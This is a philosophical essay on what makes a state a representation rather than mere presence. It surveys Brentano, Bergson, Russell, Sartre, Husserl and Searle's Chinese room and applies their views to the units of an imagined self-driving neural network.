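# What Makes a State a Representation, and Whether AI Systems Represent Anything

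## What it means for a state to be about something

A representation stands for, or is about, something else. A belief can be about Paris, and so can a novel or a street plan, while Paris is not about anything. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe as aboutness. The word in this sense has no special connection with intending to do something. Cognitive scientists explain a good deal of human and animal behaviour by positing representations in the brain, and AI researchers routinely describe what a neural network has learned in the same terms, but these researchers do not agree on what they mean by "representation". Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a collection of papers on representation in brains and AI, trace many of the difficulties to the habit of applying assumptions about maps, diagrams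 and written language to states inside a head or a machine.

The question underlying the disagreement is what a state needs, beyond existing in a system, to be about something. The French philosopher Henri Bergson answered in 1896 that it needs nothing more, because a representation is less than the thing present. Most other philosophers have looked for an additional requirement.

### A footprint, a thermometer, a map and a belief

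In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine used an animal's footprint as an example of a natural sign. Whoever sees it concludes that an animal has passed, although the animal had no wish to tell anyone so. He defined a sign as a thing that brings something else to mind. This definition depends on an observer, so it is unclear what to say about a footprint that nobody ever sees, since a footprint has the same shape and cause whether or not anyone sees it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises a similar doubt about tree rings. A forester can count them to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, and it seems awkward to call them representations.

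A thermometer, unlike a footprint, was made for a purpose, but the two are otherwise much alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists the thermometer with fingerprints, compasses and fuel gauges as a carrier of information, meaning that it would not be in its present state unless the world were a certain way. If temperature and atmospheric pressure varied together by law, the mercury would indicate the pressure just as well as the temperature, whereas a person can believe that the day is warm and have no opinion about the pressure. Information of this kind also leaves no room for mistakes. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, pointed out that nobody can consistently say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant it.

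A map can be about something and still be wrong about it. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, mentions a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe is about the St. Joseph River. If the printer had put the stripe half a mile too far north, it would still have been about the river but would have shown the wrong course. The stripe gets its meaning from the people who make and read maps, whereas a belief seems to need no reader. Someone who believes that London is crowded is in a state that is about London, and that state is false if the streets are empty, whether or not anyone else interprets it. Beliefs can even be about things that do not exist, such as Poseidon, or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

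*Presence* means only that a state exists in a system, with whatever physical and statistical relations it has to other things, such as the link between the footprint and the animal. A *representation* is a state that is about something and, on most accounts, can be wrong about it. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing neurons or a row of numbers in a computer's memory. Its *content* is what it is about, including how it presents it. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state is about something but gets it wrong.

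A thought's content is different from the object it is about. *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) notes that a thought about the Tooth Fairy has content but no object. Two thoughts can also pick out the same objects but differ in content. Every animal with a heart has a kidney, but thinking of an animal as having a heart is different from thinking of it as having a kidney.

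What makes a state a representation and what it represents are separate questions, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many theorists treat them as fairly independent. But misrepresentation connects them. Suppose a state in a frog's brain arises when a fly goes by, and occasionally when a bee does. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses this case to show that if the state's content is whatever causes it, the content becomes "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Unless something settles which causes count as the right ones, the state cannot be in error, and a state that cannot be in error looks like a mere effect of its causes rather than a representation.

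Correlation also falls short because it runs in both directions. A street plan and the streets correlate with each other, but only the plan is a representation. Whatever turns correlation into representation has to explain that difference.

### Brentano's thesis

Modern discussion of this question starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) and his 1874 book *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. Brentano wanted to define the subject matter of a scientific psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* lists six criteria he used to distinguish mental phenomena from physical ones. The best known is direction toward an object. When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love, they love something. Brentano claimed that no physical phenomenon is directed at an object in this way.

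He also wrote that the object has "intentional inexistence" in the mental act, which could mean that the object exists inside the mind or that it need not exist at all. Brentano's students saw that the first reading is absurd, because two people thinking about Paris would be thinking about two different mental items and never about the city. Brentano replied that he had never meant this, since a man who keeps his promise to marry by marrying a real woman did not promise to marry an item in his own mind. He later called directedness a "quasi-relation", because an ordinary relation requires both its terms to exist, while directedness requires only the thinker to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges, reasonably, that the new term only renames the difficulty.

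Speaks divides the claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental into two. The first is that every mental state is about something. Pains and itches look like exceptions, but a defender can reply that people feel a pain in some part of the body, so the pain may be about that part. The second is that only mental states are about anything, to which maps, sentences and fuel gauges are obvious counterexamples.

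Defenders of Brentano answer the counterexamples by distinguishing *original intentionality*, which is aboutness that a state has by itself, from *derived intentionality*, which a thing has because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. A line of ink about Napoleon's exile on Elba, for example, is about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use those marks to communicate. Speaks therefore restates the second half of the thesis as the claim that only mental phenomena have *original* intentionality. Defenders of this claim have to explain the meaning of words and maps through the meaning of thoughts. Speaks reports wide, though far from universal, agreement that some such explanation will work for language.

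Brentano is often read as also holding that nobody can explain original intentionality in other terms. Most recent philosophers reject this. Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes, summarized their attitude: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Physicists will not list aboutness beside mass and charge, so if some physical systems do represent, they must do so in virtue of facts that we can describe without the word "about".

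Daniel Dennett denies that original intentionality exists. He holds that brain states get their meaning in the same way as books and maps do, so a shopping list that someone has memorised has exactly the same status as one written in ink. The question matters for machines because the traditional distinction seems to settle in advance that any meaning they have is derived. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia whose owners load it into a computer and add a system for answering typed questions. On the traditional view, the result is still a tool, even if a naive user takes it for a thinking partner, and any meaning in it belongs to the people who built it and use it. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", and they are right that it assumes what it needs to show. Even if people give meaning to a machine's outputs, its internal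 states might also have meaning from another source.

### What "something added" could mean

Philosophers who say that a representation needs more than presence differ on what else it needs. One possibility is a further intrinsic property, which the state would keep even if its surroundings and history were entirely different. If representation depended on such a property, we could detect it by examining the state alone in enough detail.

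A state might also be about something because of its relation to the past that produced it or to something that uses it. Dennett gives the example of a vending machine in the United States that goes into a certain internal state and accepts the coin whenever someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug produces the same state, and the owners call that a mistake. A drinks company in Panama then buys the machine to take Panamanian quarter-balboas. Mints in the United States struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so the machine responds to both in the same way. Its mechanism hasn't changed, but because it is now used to take quarter-balboas, a quarter-balboa makes the state correct and an American quarter makes it an error.

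Philosophers who believe in original intentionality reply that the machine never really meant anything in either country, and that talk of its mistakes is a convenient metaphor. That reply is fair up to a point, since the example shows only that content can differ without a difference in the vehicle, not that thoughts get their content from outside. The user in a relational account can be another part of the same system as well as a person, as when the part of an animal's brain that controls movement uses signals from the part that handles vision.

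The remaining candidate is consciousness. Brentano denied that there are unconscious mental acts, and some later philosophers have made experience the source of aboutness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson takes conscious experience to be the true criterion of the mental, while John Searle requires only that a state be available to consciousness, even if nobody is conscious of it at the moment. Consciousness might turn out to be an intrinsic ingredient or to consist in relations. It deserves separate treatment because a person could know everything about a state's structure, history and use and still insist that the state is about nothing unless a subject has, or could have, an experience.

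### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a system of simple units arranged in *layers*. Each connection between units has a number attached to it, its *weight*. As Millière and Buckner explain, a unit multiplies each number coming in by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on to the next layer. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the unit computes

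*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ).

The number *a* is the unit's *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed while activations change with every input. So if a network's passing states represent anything, activations are the natural candidates for vehicles.

A network usually starts with random weights. During *training*, a program measures the error between the network's output and a target, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. The resulting weights are there because of how they, or the weights before them, affected the error, which is why some philosophers compare training to natural selection.

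Most of a language model's training is in *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give a high probability to "be". To produce text, it adds a likely token, takes the lengthened text as its new input and repeats. A network with only this training continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies, and often on people's rankings of competing answers. A finished chatbot has therefore had more than one training target.

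The word "representation" can mislead because engineers often use it for any pattern of activations that correlates with some feature of the input or passes between layers. By that definition, a network is full of representations. Whether any of them is a representation in the sense that allows for error is a separate question.

### Four test cases

An imagined driving network provides a specific case for comparing the competing views. It receives images from a camera on the front of a car and outputs steering and braking commands. Its developers trained it on recordings of careful human drivers, who brake earlier on wet roads, and measured its error as the difference between its commands and what the drivers did.

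The *raw camera image* is the grid of brightness values that enters the network. Wet tarmac reflects headlights in long streaks, so with enough computation one could work out from these values that the road is wet. But no single value rises when the road is wet, and the network has not yet computed anything.

The *idle unit* sits in a middle layer. Its activation is high for 95 of every 100 pictures of wet roads and for only 5 of every 100 pictures of dry ones. But every connection leading out of it has always had a weight of zero, so changing its activation has no effect on how the car drives. Since the unit never affected the error, training never adjusted the weights leading into it. The correlation is a by-product of what the earlier layers compute.

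The *working unit* is in the same layer as the idle unit and has the same activation for every picture. Its outgoing connections lead through later layers to the brakes, and when its activation is high, the car brakes earlier. Training shaped those connections because earlier braking on wet roads reduced the error. Sometimes fresh, dark asphalt on a dry day raises the unit's activation, and the car slows down unnecessarily. It is natural to say that the network mistook a dry road for a wet one. The idle unit's activation is also high for that picture, but few people would say that the idle unit made a mistake. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations, would do equally well on either unit. An engineer could tell them apart only by an intervention, which means changing an activation and watching what the car does.

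The *accidental copy* is a unit in an untrained network. A program set the network's starting weights at random, and by a coincidence too unlikely ever to happen in practice, they match the trained network's weights to the last digit. The copy is therefore identical to the working unit. Connected to the same kind of car, it would raise the same commands on the same roads and slow the car for the same dark asphalt. It differs only in its past, because it was never adjusted to reduce an error and nobody chose it for anything.

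Philosophers have long argued over a living version of this case. Robins and De Brigard describe an artificial replica of an organism. Intuitively, the replica represents its surroundings as the original does, but it has no evolutionary ancestors, so a theory that bases content on a history of selection has to deny this. Dennett accepts a similar denial for his vending machine. He says that if the machine had reached Panama by coincidence, its response to the first balboa would have meant nothing. But someone might have immediately noticed that it was useful and started using it, and from then on its states would have counted as detecting balboas.

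## Bergson's claim that a representation is less than the thing present

In *Matter and Memory*, Bergson held that the material world already contains everything that shows up in perception, and that an animal perceives by leaving out most of that world. People who look for an extra ingredient in representation usually start instead with matter that isn't about anything, and ask what a brain or a machine must do to produce a picture of it.

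Bergson's word *représentation* is narrower than "representation" as defined above. His 1911 translators, Nancy Margaret Paul and W. Scott Palmer, explain in a note that they use "representation" in its French sense of a mental picture, which is very often a perception. In the title of the first chapter they use "conscious presentation" instead. Bergson is therefore asking how a thing that merely exists comes to appear to someone, whereas a state in a machine could be a representation in today's sense and never appear to anyone. The translation makes his usage hard to follow. Clark (1996), in *Mysticism, Logic and the Metaphysics of Time*, found that Paul and Palmer translate the one word as "perception", "idea", "thought" and "memory" as well as "representation", and he warns readers not to trust their version.

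### Matter as images

In an introduction written for the translation, Bergson defines an *image* as an existence half-way between a "thing" and a "representation". An idealist takes a table to be a state of some mind, while a realist, as Bergson uses the word, takes it to be something that lacks the colour and hardness people find in it but can cause experiences of both. Bergson sides with someone who has read no philosophy and believes that the table is still there when nobody looks, and that it really is brown and hard. The table, the brain and the disturbance travelling along a nerve are all images in this sense, and an image is not a copy of anything.

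Murayama, in *Bergson’s Arguments for Matter as Images in Matter and Memory*, divides the thesis into two claims. The first is that material things exist independently of any mind. Bergson supports it by pointing out that physics successfully predicts events, which would be a mystery if things existed only in people's minds. The second is that the colours and textures people perceive belong to the things themselves. Bergson supports this by arguing that nobody can think of matter without such qualities. Even a physicist who reduces matter to atoms or centres of force, he says, has to conceive of them through some possible sight or touch.

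Murayama points out that this second argument assumes both that whatever is inconceivable is impossible and that matter without sensible qualities is inconceivable. He calls both premises highly contentious. The second, on which much of what follows depends, looks especially weak. Physicists describe an electron by its mass, charge and spin, and it isn't obvious that someone who understands the equations has to imagine how an electron would look or feel.

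Bergson next argues that the brain cannot create the picture of the world, because the brain is itself a small part of that world. Removing the brain would take only an insignificant detail from the universe, whereas removing the universe would remove the brain too. The philosopher A. R. Lacey objected that this appears to beg the question, since it assumes that the material world already consists of images. Murayama replies that Bergson takes that assumption as given here and is arguing against people who accept it but still credit the brain with a special power to produce appearances, as Schopenhauer did when he described objects in space and time as products of the brain's machinery. This reading answers Lacey's objection, but it leaves the argument with no force against anyone who rejects that assumption.

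Bergson has a separate argument that does not presuppose images. If the brain has only physical properties, he says, it can only receive, hold back or pass on movement. Colours as people experience them are not movements, so the brain cannot produce them. Murayama compares this with what philosophers now call the explanatory gap, the apparent impossibility of explaining from facts about neurons why anyone feels anything. Many people who acknowledge the gap leave open whether science might one day close it, but Bergson thought that no amount of knowledge would.

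Bergson thinks the brain routes signals. He compares it to a telephone exchange, which puts a call through or makes it wait but adds nothing to what the caller says. He thinks reflexes and voluntary actions differ only in complexity. In a reflex, a stimulus passes through the spinal cord and straight out to a muscle. In a voluntary action, it goes up to the brain and back down to the same motor cells, and this detour lets it reach any of several motor mechanisms.

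He supports this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon severs all of a person's sensory nerves. The rest of the universe stays as it was, but the person's perception disappears. The cuts have destroyed only the body's ability to draw from its surroundings the movements it needs to act on them. Bergson concludes that perception has to do with action. He defines matter as the whole collection of images, and the perception of matter as those same images in relation to the possible action of one of them, the perceiver's body.

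### The dilemma about addition

The central passage is on pages 26 to 28 of the translation. Bergson writes that an image can be "present without being represented", so something must distinguish the two conditions. If a represented thing has less in it than a merely present one, the present thing only has to give up part of what it was to become represented. If a represented thing had more in it, matter would have to acquire an ingredient that nothing in matter could supply, and the change from presence to representation would remain an impenetrable mystery.

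For Bergson, a thing that becomes a representation loses most of its connection with everything else. A material object, he says, acts through every one of its points on every other object and passes on all that it receives. He calls it merely a road along which changes travel through the universe. To turn it into a representation, one would have to cut it off from what comes before and after it, empty out its interior and keep only the outer skin. He accepts that, in one sense, an unconscious speck of matter therefore "perceives" far more than any human being, because influences from the entire universe reach it, while conscious perception takes in only some parts of things and some aspects of those parts.

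Living bodies, which Bergson calls *centres of indetermination*, do the isolating. They are places in the material world where an incoming influence does not automatically produce a fixed reaction. A blow determines how a stone moves, but a deer that hears a twig snap may run, freeze or keep listening. Influences that have no bearing on the animal's functions pass through it. The animal stops the rest, which Bergson says become perceptions through being isolated.

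Bergson's first comparison is with the reflection of light. Light passing from one medium into another usually bends and continues, but at some angles the boundary reflects all of it, adding nothing to the light. This is why a swimmer looking up at a slant from under water sees the surface as a mirror. In the same way, influences that interest a living body seem to bounce back from it and trace the outline of the object they came from.

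The other comparison starts from the common idea that perceiving is like taking a photograph that the brain then develops. Bergson replies that if there is a photograph, it already exists at every point of space, because influences from all of matter meet at each point. But it is transparent, like a glass plate with nothing behind it, so no picture shows. The living body acts as a black screen behind the plate, making the picture visible without adding anything to the plate.

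The screen is an awkward choice for showing that nothing is added. It contributes no lines or shading, but it is a second object, and the picture is not visible without it. The comparison also leaves out whoever is looking at the plate, as Sartre's objection shows.

### What the filtering depends on

Filtering alone isn't enough for perception, since a pane of red glass also lets through less light than reaches it, and nobody supposes that the glass perceives anything. For Bergson, an animal keeps what matters to its needs or, more generally, its functions, so what it leaves out isn't random. The perceived size and distance of an object show how soon the body could reach it or be harmed by it.

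Bergson says perception also requires a delay between stimulus and response, and appears at the moment when a stimulus does not continue into a necessary action. Where a reaction has to follow at once, perception is hardly more than contact, as in the stinging organs of jellyfish and their relatives, which both sense and defend. Sight and hearing detect things that are still far off, which is useful only to an animal that can delay its response. Bergson states as a law that "perception is master of space" to exactly the degree that action is master of time.

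*Excerpt from Matter and Memory*, Protevi's outline for students, links these ideas to the psychologist James J. Gibson's *affordances*, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal. Protevi also corrects Bergson's biology by pointing out that the bacterium *E. coli* needs a primitive working memory, as well as contact with single molecules, to follow a chemical gradient. So Bergson underestimated the simplest organisms, but the bacterium's ability to compare one moment with the next supports his general idea that perception guides action over time.

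For Bergson, a present thing becomes a represented one only once needs, possible actions and a delay are all in place, yet he insists that there is "nothing added to the image, nothing new". On the next page he says that the poverty of conscious perception includes something positive that foretells spirit, which he calls discernment. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about what an animal perceives and the second is about whether it perceives anything. On his theory, everything that appears in perception comes from the object, so discernment adds nothing to what appears, but nothing would appear without it. For example, if no creature with needs and choices were on a lawn, the same light would fall on the grass but nothing would appear to anyone.

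A defender of Bergson can answer that animals and their needs are already part of the material world, so Bergson has added no new kind of thing. This is fair, because his dilemma concerned a mental picture unlike anything in matter, and a relation between an object and a hungry animal is not mysterious in that way. But people who say that a state represents because of its history or its use can give the same answer, since these too are relations among physical things. The dilemma therefore gives no reason to prefer Bergson's account to theirs. It counts against the view that brains make inner pictures out of something wholly unlike them, and even then only if there is no other way to explain how they do it.

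Indetermination is harder to defend as something already present. On the opening page of the chapter, Bergson says that images follow laws so strictly that a perfect knowledge of the laws would probably let us calculate what will happen in each image. Two pages later, he says that a living body's action seems to add "something new to the universe and to its history". If nothing else in matter can do that, a power of free choice is the kind of addition the dilemma was meant to rule out. Bergson accepts indetermination as a fact, without deriving it from anything simpler, and infers from it that there must be perception.

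### Pure perception, memory and error

Everything so far concerns what Bergson calls *pure perception*, which "exists in theory rather than in fact". It is the perception a being would have if it lived entirely in the present and had no memory. Bergson leaves memory out at first and puts it back later, which he compares to going too far along a path to see where it leads and then retracing his steps.

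Once Bergson adds memory back, it contributes to perception in two ways. Recollections cover what the senses deliver, often so thoroughly that the present sensation only cues them. Memory also joins together the moments that make up even the briefest perception, so that the perceiver sees an enormous number of vibrations reaching the eye as a single colour. Bergson attributes most of what is subjective in perception to these two operations. He also says that memory is "superadded to matter" and, in principle, wholly independent of it. On his complete account, then, an ordinary perception is part of the thing with memory added, so the formula that a representation is less than the thing present fits only the idealized case without memory.

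Bergson's account implies, though he does not say so, that pure perception cannot misrepresent. He holds that pure perception is part of its object. When light from a point reaches the eye, he says, the image of the point forms at the point itself and nowhere else. A part cannot be false, however much of the whole it leaves out. He attributes illusion to memory, so a walker who takes a coil of rope for a snake perceives the rope's brown curve and adds the snake from memory. If a representation is a state that can be wrong about something, then reduction alone cannot produce one on Bergson's principles.

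Dreams and hallucinations look like counterexamples to the claim that images are in objects, because an image appears without the object. Bergson answers that memory plays the main part in them. He adds that many people blind from birth have intact visual centres in the brain but never form a visual image, and concludes that an external object must have played a part at least once for such images to form. His evidence is weaker than he thinks. It suggests that visual imagery needs earlier visual input, which we would also expect if the brain constructed images from what it had learned.

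### Russell on the act and its object

Bertrand Russell read a paper attacking Bergson to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 11 March 1912 and published it that July. *Russell Reads Bergson* (Vrahimis, 2019) quotes Russell's later private admission that it was "unduly flippant". *The Philosophy of Bergson* (Russell and Carr, 1914) reprinted the paper with a reply by H. Wildon Carr, a philosopher who admired Bergson.

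Russell charged that Bergson confuses the act of knowing with the thing known. Seeing a tree is an event in someone's life that ends when they shut their eyes, but the tree is still there. The distinction is clearest in memory, since a person can remember today a storm that happened last year. Bergson uses "image" for both the seeing and the tree, which hides the distinction. Russell complained that Bergson identifies perception with its object so completely that he "almost refuses to call it mental at all".

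Bergson declined to reply himself and called Carr's answer excellent. In a passage that Clark quotes, Carr says Russell had not understood which problem Bergson's theory of lived time, the doctrine of duration, addressed. Carr could not see what a general theory of the objects of knowledge had to do with it. This does not clear Bergson, because he could have conflated two things while working on a different problem. Karin Costelloe, a philosopher and Russell's niece by marriage, published another defence in 1914. Clark considers it better than Carr's, but the point he reports from it is more about time than perception. Costelloe argued that Russell never addressed Bergson's assumption that change is a process and not a series of points.

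Murayama's reconstruction supports a stronger reply, although he does not direct it at this charge. Bergson concludes that the qualities belong to the object only after rejecting two alternatives. He argues that the colours in perception cannot come from the brain, because the brain could only produce movement. He also argues that perception cannot be an assembly of sensations without size or position, because such sensations could never add up to something spread out in space. His conclusion may be false, but he has argued for it, so "confusion" is the wrong word.

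Bergson also keeps a version of Russell's distinction. He says the same image belongs to two systems. In the system science describes, each image varies with the images around it, while in perception all the images vary with the position and possible actions of one body. The act of perceiving can then be the object's relation to that body. But a relation between a tree and an observer is not part of the tree. If this is how Bergson answers Russell, a perception consists of part of a thing together with that thing's relation to a perceiver, and describing it only as less than the thing is misleading.

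### Sartre on isolation

Jean-Paul Sartre had first defined himself against Bergson. According to Senses of Cinema's *Holidays and the Movies in Sartre's Imagination*, he went back to *Matter and Memory* to find both what attracted him and what he needed to surpass. In his first book, *L'Imagination* (1936), Sartre objects to the idea of isolation. Bergson says that images exist unperceived, so they are not conscious at first. Cutting one off from its neighbours leaves a smaller image that is still not conscious, and the cut doesn't explain why the smaller image would begin to appear, or to whom. Sartre had by then read Husserl, who held that a picture depicts something only for a consciousness that takes it as a picture.

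Bergson gives the best answer in his third chapter. He argues that people find unconscious mental states hard to imagine because they take consciousness to be the essential property of anything mental. He suggests that consciousness is only the mark of the present, meaning what is now acting or about to act. Everyone believes that the rooms on the other side of the wall exist while nobody is looking at them. Bergson is willing to call such unperceived things a kind of unconscious representation, and he sees no reason why past experiences should not survive in a similar way. On this view, an image becomes conscious by bearing on what a body may do next, not by having consciousness added from outside, and it appears to the creature whose body that is.

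This deals fairly well with the question of whom the image appears to. Bergson's perceiver is more than a point in space, since each person also knows their own body from within, through pain and other feelings. Bergson does much less to explain why bearing on action should make anything appear at all. He says earlier in the book that he has no need to deduce consciousness, because anyone who assumes a material world has already assumed images. His defence therefore depends again on the premise that nobody can conceive of matter without colour or texture. Someone who accepts this premise only has to explain why perception is so limited, which Bergson does, but Sartre's objection stands for anyone who doubts it.

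### The driving network

Bergson wrote nothing about artificial networks, so any verdict on the four test cases is an inference from his text. He would reject the question as asked, because he says that the nervous system does not make representations or even prepare them. If no brain state is a representation, no network activation is one either. He would instead ask whether the whole car is a centre of action, so that part of the road stands out for it. If so, the wetness would appear on the road rather than in a middle layer of the network.

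His criteria can still sort the four cases by what each would contribute. The raw camera image corresponds to the rods and cones of the eye, which in his account merely receive excitations and don't produce perception on their own. The image is less than the scene, since the camera records only some of the light arriving from one direction, but nothing that concerns an action has happened yet.

The idle unit resembles an animal's visual system after someone has cut the optic nerve. Bergson says that the cut breaks a thread binding the object to the animal's motor mechanisms, and that vision then becomes powerless and therefore unconscious. In the idle unit the break comes after the signal has arrived, but the result is the same, because the unit cannot pass anything about the road to the brakes. The working unit does pass the signal on. Bergson's theory therefore distinguishes two units that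 a probe could not tell apart, which counts in its favour. But reduction does not explain the difference between them. Both units discard the same information, so neither is "less" than the other, and they differ only in their connection to action.

Whether even the working unit could belong to a centre of indetermination depends on how strictly one takes the term. Anyone who knows the trained weights and the camera image can calculate the command to the brakes. Bergson's centres are places where matter does not transmit influences mechanically, and he says their indetermination escapes experiment and calculation. He also says that perception shrinks when a stable habit supplies a ready-made response, and a trained network with fixed weights is very like a collection of habits. Adding a random-number generator would not help, because he says the choice of a reaction must draw on past experience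 and cannot be the work of chance. He reserves such centres for living matter, and the braking serves the needs of the people in the car. On the strict reading, then, a deterministic network is not a centre of indetermination, and none of the four cases contributes to a representation.

A looser reading takes indetermination to be the number of motor paths that one stimulus can open, which is how Bergson measures it when he describes the brain. A deterministic network can have many such paths. Later layers might combine the wet-road signal with the car's speed, the curve ahead and the distance to the next vehicle, so that the same activation leads to hard braking in one situation and none in another. By that measure, the driving network would have some indetermination, and the working unit would contribute to it. This reading is easier to apply and to believe, but it is a revision, because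 Bergson thought the brain's structure mattered for the real freedom it allowed, and a count of paths leaves that freedom out.

The theory of pure perception ignores the past, so it treats the accidental copy exactly as it treats the working unit. Once memory is included, the two may differ. Russell thought one of the best things in Bergson was his distinction between two ways the past survives: as a motor mechanism, such as the ability to recite a poem by heart, and as the recollection of a particular event, such as one occasion of reading the poem. Trained weights resemble the motor mechanism, and neither network recollects any particular wet road.

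On a dry day, dark asphalt makes the car slow down. Pure perception cannot be mistaken here, since the dark surface really is in front of the camera. If there is an error, Bergson would have to trace it to the past, perhaps to the wet roads whose effects survive in the trained weights. This stretches his account, because he blames illusions on recollections and not on habits. If this extension is legitimate, the working unit can be wrong about the asphalt but the accidental copy cannot, because no wet road helped form it.

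## The view that consciousness or an interpreter must be added

Sartre asked Bergson why an image that nobody perceives should begin to appear to someone just because it loses its connections with its neighbours. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it), had already argued that nothing in a picture taken by itself makes it a picture. He and several later philosophers hold that a representation needs a conscious subject as well as presence.

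### Husserl on pictures and apprehension

Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900–01) attacks the theory that people think of things outside them by having images of those things in their minds. Husserl argues that resemblance, however exact, does not make one thing an image of another, so a mental image could not be about a tree just because it looks like the tree. Two eggs resemble each other more than any portrait resembles its sitter, but neither egg is a picture of the other. Someone can learn that an object is red or round by inspecting it, but not that it is a picture. A mind that had only the image could not compare it with the tree, so the resemblance would mean nothing to it. Husserl concludes that a thing becomes a picture when someone who sees it uses it to mean something else, and he says the same of signs.

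He also denies that being about something consists in being caused by it. A viewer may enjoy a painted battle between centaurs, but no such battle took place, so it cannot have caused the enjoyment.

These are good arguments against the idea that a state is about whatever it resembles or whatever causes it. Husserl goes further and claims that the relation to an object "can in principle be found in nothing else" but consciousness. He has not shown this, because his discussion of pictures does not rule out that a mechanism without experience could also use one thing in place of another.

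According to Husserl, consciousness contributes *apprehension*, which the English translation mostly calls "interpretation" or "apperception". When someone turns a box around, their sensations keep changing but they go on seeing one box, because they take the different sensations in the same sense. Husserl thinks the same sensations could also serve for perceiving different objects. For example, someone admiring a pattern of curved lines may suddenly realise that it is writing, and this requires no new sensation. Husserl calls apprehension "our surplus" over the mere existence of sensation, a view directly opposed to Bergson's.

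Husserl's best-known example is a visitor to a waxworks who meets a charming lady on the stairs. She seems to know him, but she is a wax figure that the owners put there as a joke. The visitor first sees a woman, and then sees a figure that represents a woman. The example illustrates apprehension well, although Husserl says only that what the senses supply is partly the same in both perceptions.

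Husserl uses the waxwork case mainly to reject the theory that perceiving something is having a neutral idea of it and adding belief. On that theory, discovering the trick would remove the belief and leave the idea unchanged. Instead, the visitor's attention wanders between the woman and the wax, which exclude each other, and what he first saw contained no such conflict. Husserl infers that the belief was never a separate layer. So although he calls apprehension a surplus, it is an aspect of the whole experience and cannot exist without it, just as a motion's direction cannot exist without the motion.

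### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program can never be enough for intentionality. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People infer that he did not eat the hamburger, and Schank's program could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants. Searle rejected the claim, which he called "strong AI", that such a program literally understands the story.

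Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands out "answers". He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand. Searle argues that in the Chinese case he has everything a computer running the program would have but understands nothing, so the program cannot be what produces understanding.

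Searle later put the argument in premises, which are summarized in notes on Searle from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. A program consists of *syntax*, or rules for handling symbols by their form, while minds have *semantics*, or contents. Syntax cannot be enough for semantics because the same system of rules fits indefinitely many interpretations. For example, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if engineers let high voltage stand for "true", but "or" if they let low voltage stand for "true", and nothing inside the circuit determines which reading is correct. Searle concludes that any intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them, which makes it derived in the sense introduced earlier.

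The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese, so he concludes that nothing in him would. This does not follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Each key of a piano is light, for example, although the piano is heavy. Searle's better answer is that the English speaker in him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the memorised rules connect Chinese symbols only with one another.

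One response to that answer is the *robot reply*, which connects the symbols to the world by putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle replies that he could be inside the robot, too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed out would move the limbs, but he would not know this. He is right that he would be as ignorant as before. But he is playing the part of a processor, and people who offer the robot reply claim that the robot's connections to its surroundings give its states content, not that the processor understands anything. His ignorance of those connections does not show that this claim is false.

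Searle argues that even a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese, since a man could carry out the same steps by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes without understanding Chinese. He holds that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, and that a simulation need not have the powers of what it simulates, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He allows that a machine made of different material might have the right powers, but he does not say what they are, so we cannot use his argument to check whether a given machine has them.

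The thought experiment also concerns understanding, which requires more than having states that are about something. Part of a person's brain may signal that an edge in view is vertical without that person, or anything else, understanding the signal. So even if Searle is right that no program understands a story, a network might contain states that are about a wet road and can be wrong about it.

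### From content to possible consciousness

In the 1980 article, Searle appealed to the brain's causal powers and did not make content depend on consciousness. He added that link in later work, with an argument about what he called *aspectual shape*. People always think of a thing under some aspect. For example, someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle claims that this difference is plain in conscious thought, but that no description of behaviour or of neurons could fully capture it. He also holds that an unconscious state consists only of neurons and what they can do. So he concludes that an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only if it is the kind of state that could produce a conscious thought with that shape.

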